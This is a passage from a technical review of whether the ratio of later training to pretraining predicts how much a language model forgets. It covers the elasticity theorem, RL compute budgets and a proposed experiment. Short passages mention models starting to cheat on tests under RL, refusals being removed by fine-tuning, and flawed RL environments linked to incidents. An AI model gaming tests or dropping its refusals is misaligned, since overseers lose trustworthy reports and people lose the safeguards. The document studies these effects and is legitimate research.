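where q is the later summed learning rate divided by the earlier one, S_pre. But the quotient appears only in the term that reduces forgetting, which represents what the model would have gained from more pretraining. The table keeps q at 0.25 and uses the same constants as before, including the assumed β of 0.3.

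| Pretraining tokens | Later tokens | Rise in loss on old text |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 5 billion | 0.11 |
| 160 billion | 40 billion | 0.19 |
| 1.6 trillion | 400 billion | 0.23 |

The last row is far outside the range of the data, but the rise nearly doubles between the first two rows. Under a ratio law, it would be the same in both.

At a fixed learning rate, Springer and colleagues found the opposite of what a ratio law predicts. The ratio of later training to pretraining was 32 times smaller for their longest pretraining run than for their shortest, so the law predicts less forgetting after the longest run. They found more, so b was negative.

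They also prove a version of this for a simple linear network. Each extra pattern that the network learns in pretraining adds roughly

(strength in the new task − strength in the old task)²

to the damage from fine-tuning. A square can't be negative, so longer pretraining never reduces the damage. The proof assumes that the new task uses the same patterns at greater strengths, and real language models needn't satisfy that.

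Unlike Bethune and colleagues, Marek and colleagues varied model size and pretraining length separately. However, they stopped fine-tuning when the model reached a target loss on the new text instead of setting the amount of later training in advance, so their grid can't show whether forgetting depends on the quotient.

### What a token quotient leaves out

Even for a fixed model size and pretraining length, the quotient omits choices that greatly affect forgetting, such as the pretraining optimizer. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, two optimizers given the same number of tokens produced models whose later forgetting differed fivefold. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compares AdamW with Muon, another optimizer. When each optimizer's best pretrained model was fine-tuned, Muon had the better trade-off between learning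 and forgetting only up to a certain amount of pretraining, and that amount was substantially smaller for larger models.

Later tokens also differ in how much forgetting they cause. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions. At equal compute, making more passes over fewer examples lowered its MMLU score less than using more distinct examples. Joshi and colleagues found that a third pass over their data at a low learning rate caused no apparent extra forgetting, though it increased later training by half.

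The threshold would also differ between tests. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, performance fell mostly on tasks where the model had to write out an answer. Scores on MMLU and three other multiple-choice tests stayed fairly stable.

In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, lowering the learning rate delayed the loss of content more than the loss of behavior, so a ratio that was right for both at one learning rate would be wrong for at least one of them at another. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can bring the loss of content forward to about

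1/(learning rate × decay strength)

steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay strength of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps. A penalty that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values can instead preserve the content. Neither setting changed how soon the behavior disappeared.

### The nearest claim: elasticity

The published result that comes closest to a ratio is a theorem by Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that further training tends to return a fine-tuned model to what it learned in pretraining. Their theorem concerns a model that has learned a large pretraining set and a much smaller alignment set (examples of desired behavior). A third set, smaller still, then disturbs it. Up to a constant,

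rate of change on alignment text = k × rate of change on pretraining text

where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set, and the change is in how well the model can predict, or compress, each text.

The strongest version of the claim is that the quantity of pretraining alone protects pretrained behavior, and does so proportionally. Tice and colleagues pretrained their models on 550 billion tokens and used about 4 billion for supervised fine-tuning, so k, the ratio of the two, is about 140. If the claim holds, a small disturbance should affect what the models learned in fine-tuning more than 100 times as fast as what they learned in pretraining. That would give a quantitative argument to people who expect pretrained character to outlast later training because pretraining is larger.

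But k compares two datasets that the model has already learned, so it isn't an overwriting ratio, which would compare the new data with pretraining. The theorem also applies only when the third dataset is much smaller than the alignment set, so it doesn't give the amount of new data at which pretrained behavior is gone.

Its central assumption is that the model's predictions are an average of the three datasets weighted by size, as if the model had trained on all of them together. The order of training makes no difference. This premise does imply a ratio law. If the later data is q times as large as the pretraining data and the two don't overlap, old text keeps a share 1/(1 + q) of the probability, and its loss rises by

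ln(1 + q)

That is 0.01 when q is 0.01, 0.10 when q is 0.1, and 0.69 when q is 1. Training on one dataset after another does much more damage. For the 41-million-weight model, Bethune and colleagues' law gives a rise of 0.68 after fine-tuning on a set of arXiv papers 0.6% as large as its pretraining data. The averaging premise gives a rise of 0.006, or still only about 0.07 when counting every repeated token in the whole run.

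The theorem has a problem with signs as well. Ji and colleagues measure compression as a constant minus the code length, so higher values mean better prediction, although they describe lower values as better. In the theorem this quantity rises for both datasets, which literally means that the disturbance improves the model's predictions of both. They reach this result by dropping a term as large as the one they keep. Restoring it gives slopes proportional to

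pretraining text: −1/(k² × (s² − 1))

alignment text: +1/(k × (s² − 1))

where s is the exponent of the heavy-tailed Pareto distribution that they assume for all three datasets. The factor of k survives, but prediction of the alignment text now improves while prediction of the pretraining text gets worse. The reason is that an unrelated third dataset makes the mixture less dominated by pretraining text. The case for elasticity therefore has to rest on the experiments.

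In the main experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more of the positive reviews or safe answers scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

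These results fit elasticity, but there are other possible explanations. The second dataset taught the opposite behavior, so a model could lose the first behavior quickly just by learning the new examples, without reverting toward its pretrained behavior. Training on neutral text would be a better test. The TinyLlama result could also reflect the greater sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found in heavily pretrained models. All these tests measure how long fine-tuned behavior lasts, not how long pretrained behavior does.

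In another experiment, they saved three copies of a model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies on later copies' answers and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier copies' answers gave a lower loss in all 27 comparisons, though in one case by only 0.0002. This may just mean that the earlier copies' answers were easier to predict.

Ji and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much training data it takes for elasticity to appear.

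### Replies to elasticity

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, explain the same rebound without using dataset sizes. In a simplified version of their theory, the force pushing a model away from aligned answers at one position in the text is

rebound = −P × C₁ + (1 − P) × C₂

P is the probability that the model gives an aligned answer. C₁ is the sum of the squared token probabilities within aligned answers, and C₂ is the same sum for the other answers. Both sums are larger when the model concentrates its probability on a few wordings.

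Suppose P is 0.9 and the unaligned answers are spread evenly over ten tokens, so C₂ is 0.1. If the aligned answers are also spread evenly over ten tokens, the rebound is −0.08. If they are spread over only two, C₁ is 0.5 and the rebound is −0.44. Behavior learned from narrow examples should therefore be easier to reverse, and Huang and colleagues found this when they varied the diversity of the fine-tuning data.

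They also found that models relearned aligned behavior faster the second time, even after other training had weakened it. A simple pull toward pretraining wouldn't explain this. But their equations describe small changes over short fine-tuning runs, so they can't predict the effects of later training that approaches the length of pretraining.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) accepts elasticity but finds that some examples trigger the return to pretrained behavior more than others. If so, the amount of new data wouldn't be enough to predict the loss, even if the elastic theory holds.

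### The quotients that experiments cover

Published runs cover quotients from about two millionths to more than 1, a span of nearly six orders of magnitude.

| Source | Pretraining tokens | Later tokens | Quotient | Pretraining length varied separately from size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalajdzievski | 2 trillion | 4.3 million | 0.000002 | No |
| Bethune and colleagues | 5.1–100 billion | 0.3–30 million, repeated | 0.000003–0.006 | No |
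| Marek and colleagues, math | 30 billion | 10 million, repeated | 0.0003 | In other runs |
| Biderman and colleagues, Python | 2 trillion | 0.25–20 billion | 0.0001–0.01 | No |
| Gu and colleagues | 200 billion | 20 billion | 0.1 | No |
| Wang and colleagues, one setup | 160 billion | 40 billion | 0.25 | In other runs |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | 300 billion | 300 billion | 1 | No |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 4.2 trillion | 6 trillion | 1.43 | No |

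It would be a mistake to join these runs into one curve. Bethune and colleagues' smallest models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress at a quotient of at most 0.006, while DeepSeek-Coder-V2 kept its broad competence at a quotient more than 200 times as high. The two cases differ in model size, replay and how forgetting was measured, and an overwriting ratio would have to hold despite such differences.

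### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could run the missing experiment affordably by pretraining a 200-million-weight model on web text without code, at a constant learning rate. After 4, 20, 100 and 500 billion tokens, they would copy the model and decay the copy's learning rate to zero, so that all four copies finished pretraining in the same way. They would then train each copy on code and measure forgetting when the number of code tokens reached 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of that copy's pretraining tokens. At each of these points, they would also branch off another copy, decay its learning rate and test it, to avoid counting temporary damage as forgetting.

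If an overwriting ratio exists, all four copies should lose the same amount when later training is the same percentage of pretraining. If Wang and colleagues are right, the copies with more pretraining should lose more, because they also get more later training. The gap would be wider still if those copies have the kind of sensitivity that Springer and colleagues found.

Repeating the later training at three learning rates, with and without 10% replay, would show whether the ratio depends on the training recipe. Repeating the three longest pretraining runs with a 1-billion-weight model would test the effect of model size. All of this would take about 4% of the compute used to pretrain Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, using the standard estimate of six operations per weight per token and not counting the extra decay branches.

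The researchers would need to measure loss on old text, KL divergence from the original model and the number of lost facts, and set a threshold for each measure in advance. They should also run Zheng and colleagues' retraining test on every copy, because a model could stop using its knowledge at a far lower ratio than the one at which it loses that knowledge.

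## Applying the fitted laws to reinforcement-learning budgets

Nobody has run that kind of experiment for RL either. Anyone who wants to estimate how much pretrained behavior survives a large RL stage has to borrow a law fitted to next-token training. The estimate rests on five premises:

1. RL uses a known fraction of the compute used in pretraining.
2. That fraction converts into an amount of later training, such as a number of tokens.
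3. Laws fitted to next-token training also hold for RL.
4. They hold far beyond the data that researchers used to fit them.
5. Loss on old text tracks the behavior of interest.

### How much compute goes into RL

Developers publish little about how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning (RL). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports a disclosure by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP (floating-point operations) to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a clarification that this total includes RL. In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, since the disclosure covers only "most" models. The total also doesn't show how much of the compute went to RL.

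The highest figure comes from the coding-tool company Cursor. According to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, Cursor disclosed that RL for its Composer 1.5 model used more compute than the base model's pretraining. The lowest is for Instella-MoE, which generated about 717,000 answers in its RL stage. At an assumed 1,000 tokens each, that is 0.7 billion tokens, or 0.01% of the number used in pretraining. Outsiders guess that RL takes from about 20% to more than half of all training compute at the leading labs, but none of these guesses has a reliable source.

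RL's share of spending can also differ from its share of arithmetic. In its cost estimates, the research group Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and RL 5–20%, because generating answers uses the hardware less efficiently. On those assumptions, a developer who gave both stages equal chip time would do between one-seventh and four-thirds as much arithmetic in RL as in pretraining.

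### Converting compute into training

Training on one token is usually estimated to take about 6 operations per weight, and generating one about 2, so a token that the model generates and then trains on takes about 8. If the developer discards half the answers, perhaps because every attempt at a question got the same score, each token used for training requires 10 operations per weight, and generation takes 40% of the compute.

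*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) converts RL compute into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens to compare the two kinds of training on equal budgets. This is reasonable, but equal compute doesn't mean equal change to the weights. The mixture also reserved 20% of the budget for problems in the range covered by pretraining, to prevent forgetting, so the comparison can't show what either method would do without replay.

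In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) divides RL compute into generating answers, updating the weights and evaluating rewards, and recommends that papers report the split. This split matters for forgetting because only the updates change the weights.

A made-up example shows how much the choice of unit matters. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights is pretrained on 10 trillion tokens, in batches of 10 million tokens at an average learning rate of 10⁻⁴. In RL, it then writes and learns from 1 trillion tokens, in answers of 10,000 tokens each. Each RL step uses 512 answers and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, as in Instella-MoE's RL stage. Chip time is calculated from the midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges.

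| What one counts | Pretraining | RL | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip time | 6.7 million hours | 1.8 million hours | 27% |
| Steps | 1 million | 195,000 | 20% |
| Compute | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 8 × 10²³ FLOP | 13% |
| Tokens | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 10% |
| Summed learning rate | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| Predictions or rewards | 10 trillion | 100 million | 0.001% |

The same RL stage is more than a quarter as large as pretraining by one measure and a hundred-thousandth as large by another. If a lab spent 27% as much chip time on RL as on pretraining, entering 0.27 into a law fitted to tokens makes the input wrong by a factor of nearly three.

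Summed learning rate is probably the best of these units, since it at least reflects how far the weights could have moved. With the constants used earlier, the law from Wang and colleagues gives a shift of about 0.16 for this RL stage, compared with 0.25 for the same number of steps at 2 × 10⁻⁴, a typical rate for continued pretraining. For Instella-MoE's 1,400 steps, it gives about 0.01. These figures still rest on treating an RL step as a step on new text.

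### From 30 million tokens to a trillion

The largest dataset in the experiments by Bethune and colleagues had 30 million tokens. Going from there to 1 trillion is a 33,000-fold increase, while their own test of extrapolation covered a tenfold one. In their law, the part of the loss rise that depends on data grows by

(1 trillion / 30 million)^β

which is 2.8 when β is 0.10 and 148 when β is 0.48. The table applies this to four kinds of later text, without replay and leaving out the fixed rise of 0.05 or 0.06.

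| Later text | β | Growth from 30 million to 1 trillion tokens | Predicted rise, 1.27 billion weights | Predicted rise, 100 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 0.10 | 2.8-fold | 0.06 | 0.006 |
| arXiv papers | 0.30 | 23-fold | 1.1 | 0.04 |
| Math exercises | 0.44 | 98-fold | 14 | 0.5 |
| Books | 0.48 | 148-fold | 5.3 | 0.15 |

The prediction of 14 for math exercises isn't credible, since even random guessing would give these models a total loss of only 10.4. The curve very likely bends before that point.

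The estimates in the last column look more plausible, but they require a second extrapolation, to a model nearly 80 times larger than any in the experiments. Nobody has fitted constants for RL, so the estimates also depend on which text RL is assumed to resemble, and that choice changes them almost a hundredfold. A model's own answers might be closer to familiar web text than to math exercises, which would favor the smaller estimates.

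The other two laws level off. Kalajdzievski's curve has almost reached its ceiling after 2,600 steps, or at most about 43 million tokens at that experiment's batch size. In the law from Wang and colleagues, the shift grows from about 0.01 at 30 million tokens to 0.25 at 1 trillion if the learning rate stays at 2 × 10⁻⁴, and after that it can grow by only another 0.02. The three laws measure different things, so their levels aren't comparable, but their shapes lead to opposite expectations about the effect of making RL ten times longer.

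Of the three laws, the one from Wang and colleagues has the best support for long runs, because they trained on tens of billions of tokens. By their account, forgetting stops growing only when there is nothing left to forget, so a ceiling isn't necessarily reassuring.

### Whether next-token laws describe RL

RL trains the model on its own answers and usually causes less forgetting than SFT for the same gain. A law fitted to next-token training would therefore tend to overstate the forgetting from an RL stage that teaches the same amount. It could still understate the forgetting from a very long stage, since RL can continue for as long as a developer has problems to set, and models in long runs have lost abilities they showed earlier.

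The effect of RL also depends on the starting model. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion weights on human chess games, fine-tuned them on synthetic reasoning and then used RL on chess puzzles. Pretraining loss predicted performance after a given amount of RL, and reward rose faster in models with more pretraining, roughly in proportion to the number of pretraining tokens. A 1-billion-weight model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. The study didn't measure what the models forgot, but if the same amount of RL teaches a heavily pretrained model more, it may also change that model more, so a law for RL needs a term for pretraining length.

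Their results also complicate the idea that RL only selects from what a model already does. On easy puzzles, RL strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred, but on hard ones it brought out correct moves that had been nearly absent after SFT.

### What the labs' loss figures can show

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using pretraining loss to compare developers' progress and inform shared safety standards. It is unclear whether these data can show how much large RL stages make a model forget.

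Published pretraining losses can't show how much a model forgot during RL, because they describe the model before RL. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL stage. A Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index. According to the research newsletter SemiAnalysis, the two models share a base. If so, their pretraining losses would match however much o1 forgot during RL.

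To measure forgetting, a lab would have to run the finished model on the same text again. Even that would miss much of what people care about. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), and a model could predict that code as well as before while treating people quite differently.

### The case that pretraining dominates

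Some people expect pretraining to shape a model more than RL does until RL makes up about 99.9% of training tokens. They reason that pretraining provides a training signal at every token, while an RL task may take 1,000 tokens to produce one score. RL would then need 1,000 times as many tokens as pretraining to provide as many signals. With answers of 10,000 tokens, the threshold would be 99.99%.

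A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, so RL can't plausibly teach a model as many facts as pretraining did. Pachocki likewise says that the other methods used to build AI mostly make use of the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data.

But the count is a poor guide to forgetting. An RL update applies each score to every token in the answer, so a single score can change how the model writes thousands of tokens. More importantly, a model can be damaged without learning anything, as Springer and colleagues' models were by random noise. AdamW makes this more of a concern in RL because it enlarges the updates from weak gradients, although random updates partly cancel out.

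*RL Forgets!* measured a drop in general abilities after far less training than pretraining had involved. This rules out 99.9% as a threshold below which a model's earlier abilities are safe, though it doesn't show that RL replaces what pretraining taught. People who make the argument generally concede that 99.9% is too high.

Readable reasoning is fairly weak evidence about whether RL has remade a model, because a model's choices can change a lot while its English stays the same. People also cite it to argue that RL hasn't remade models, since RL usually rewards only the final answer, yet most models still reason in recognizable English. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a forum post, argues that enough RL can make reasoning less readable and less faithful to how the model reaches its answer. The post proposes that weak RL may mostly select among humanlike characters the model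 already knows, while strong RL produces strategies that belong to none of them. It offers no estimate of where the transition lies.

### The case that a little RL is enough

The opposing argument is that goals and habits may be a tiny part of what a model stores, in which case a reward aimed at them could change them with very little compute. A model can stop refusing harmful requests, or start cheating on tests, and still keep nearly all its knowledge.

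A fine-tuning result gives this some support. Zheng and colleagues removed a chat model's refusals with ten examples, but they restored the refusals just as easily, so the training changed which behavior the model showed. RL may be less efficient than fine-tuning at changing which behavior a model shows, because it can only reinforce behavior that the model sometimes produces.

Kaplan's figures show that later training can greatly change a model's capabilities with almost no change in pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3. The test setups differed between models, and reasoning models also score higher by working longer on each question. These scores measure ability, and a model can become much more capable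 without losing its earlier character.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that limiting only pretraining would push developers toward more RL, which may carry a greater risk of behavior that departs from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks in which a model earns rewards, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If they did, the behavior that gets rewarded can matter more than the amount of compute used for RL, and no law based on compute or tokens would predict the result.

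### Whether RL's share will keep growing

RL's share of training has grown. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift from scaling up pretraining to scaling up RL. SemiAnalysis says that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that its gains over 18 months therefore came from later training alone. Cursor also kept the same pretrained base when it scaled up RL twentyfold for Composer 1.5. When the base stays fixed and RL grows, the ratio of later to earlier training can rise quickly.

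Pretraining has since started to improve faster. Cotra and Denain estimate that the loss of OpenAI's base models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, dates the change to GPT-5.3. One therefore can't project RL's growth from a fixed base. The faster decline doesn't establish that pretraining's share of compute is rising, though, because better data and methods also lower the loss.

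Theory gives no firm forecast either. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a mathematical model of training that is simple enough to solve. It finds that pretraining should get the largest share of compute, and that the best share for RL first rises with the total budget and then falls, but real developers may face a different trade-off. Epoch AI, replying to the philosopher Toby Ord, also cautions that data on RL scaling are limited and that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Greater efficiency would make compute an even worse measure of how much RL has changed a model, since the same amount of compute would produce more change each year.

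### What a law for RL would have to measure

A usable law would probably have two parts, one predicting how far the model drifts from its earlier predictions as RL continues, and the other predicting how much it forgets at a given drift. *RL's Razor* offers a candidate for the second part, at least for short runs. The first part is missing, and it matters because a run 100 times longer could multiply the KL divergence by anything from 100 to 10,000, depending on how consistently the updates point in the same direction.

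Researchers who wanted to fit such a law would need to record:

- the number of weight updates, their learning rate and batch size, the length of the answers, and the share of answers that carried any signal;
- KL divergence from both the pretrained model and the model at the start of RL, so as not to blame RL for changes made by SFT;
- the behavior of interest itself, on prompts unlike the RL tasks, with many samples from each of many saved copies;
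- the same RL applied to models with different amounts of pretraining.

They should also include a run with random rewards. It would teach the model nothing useful, so any forgetting would come from the weight changes alone. Comparing it with an ordinary run would show how much of the forgetting depends on what the reward teaches, which is the main point the two sides dispute.

Researchers could test the law by fitting it to the first tenth of a long RL run and predicting forgetting over the rest. Labs that save copies of their models during RL could try this on existing runs, though they would have to test the copies.
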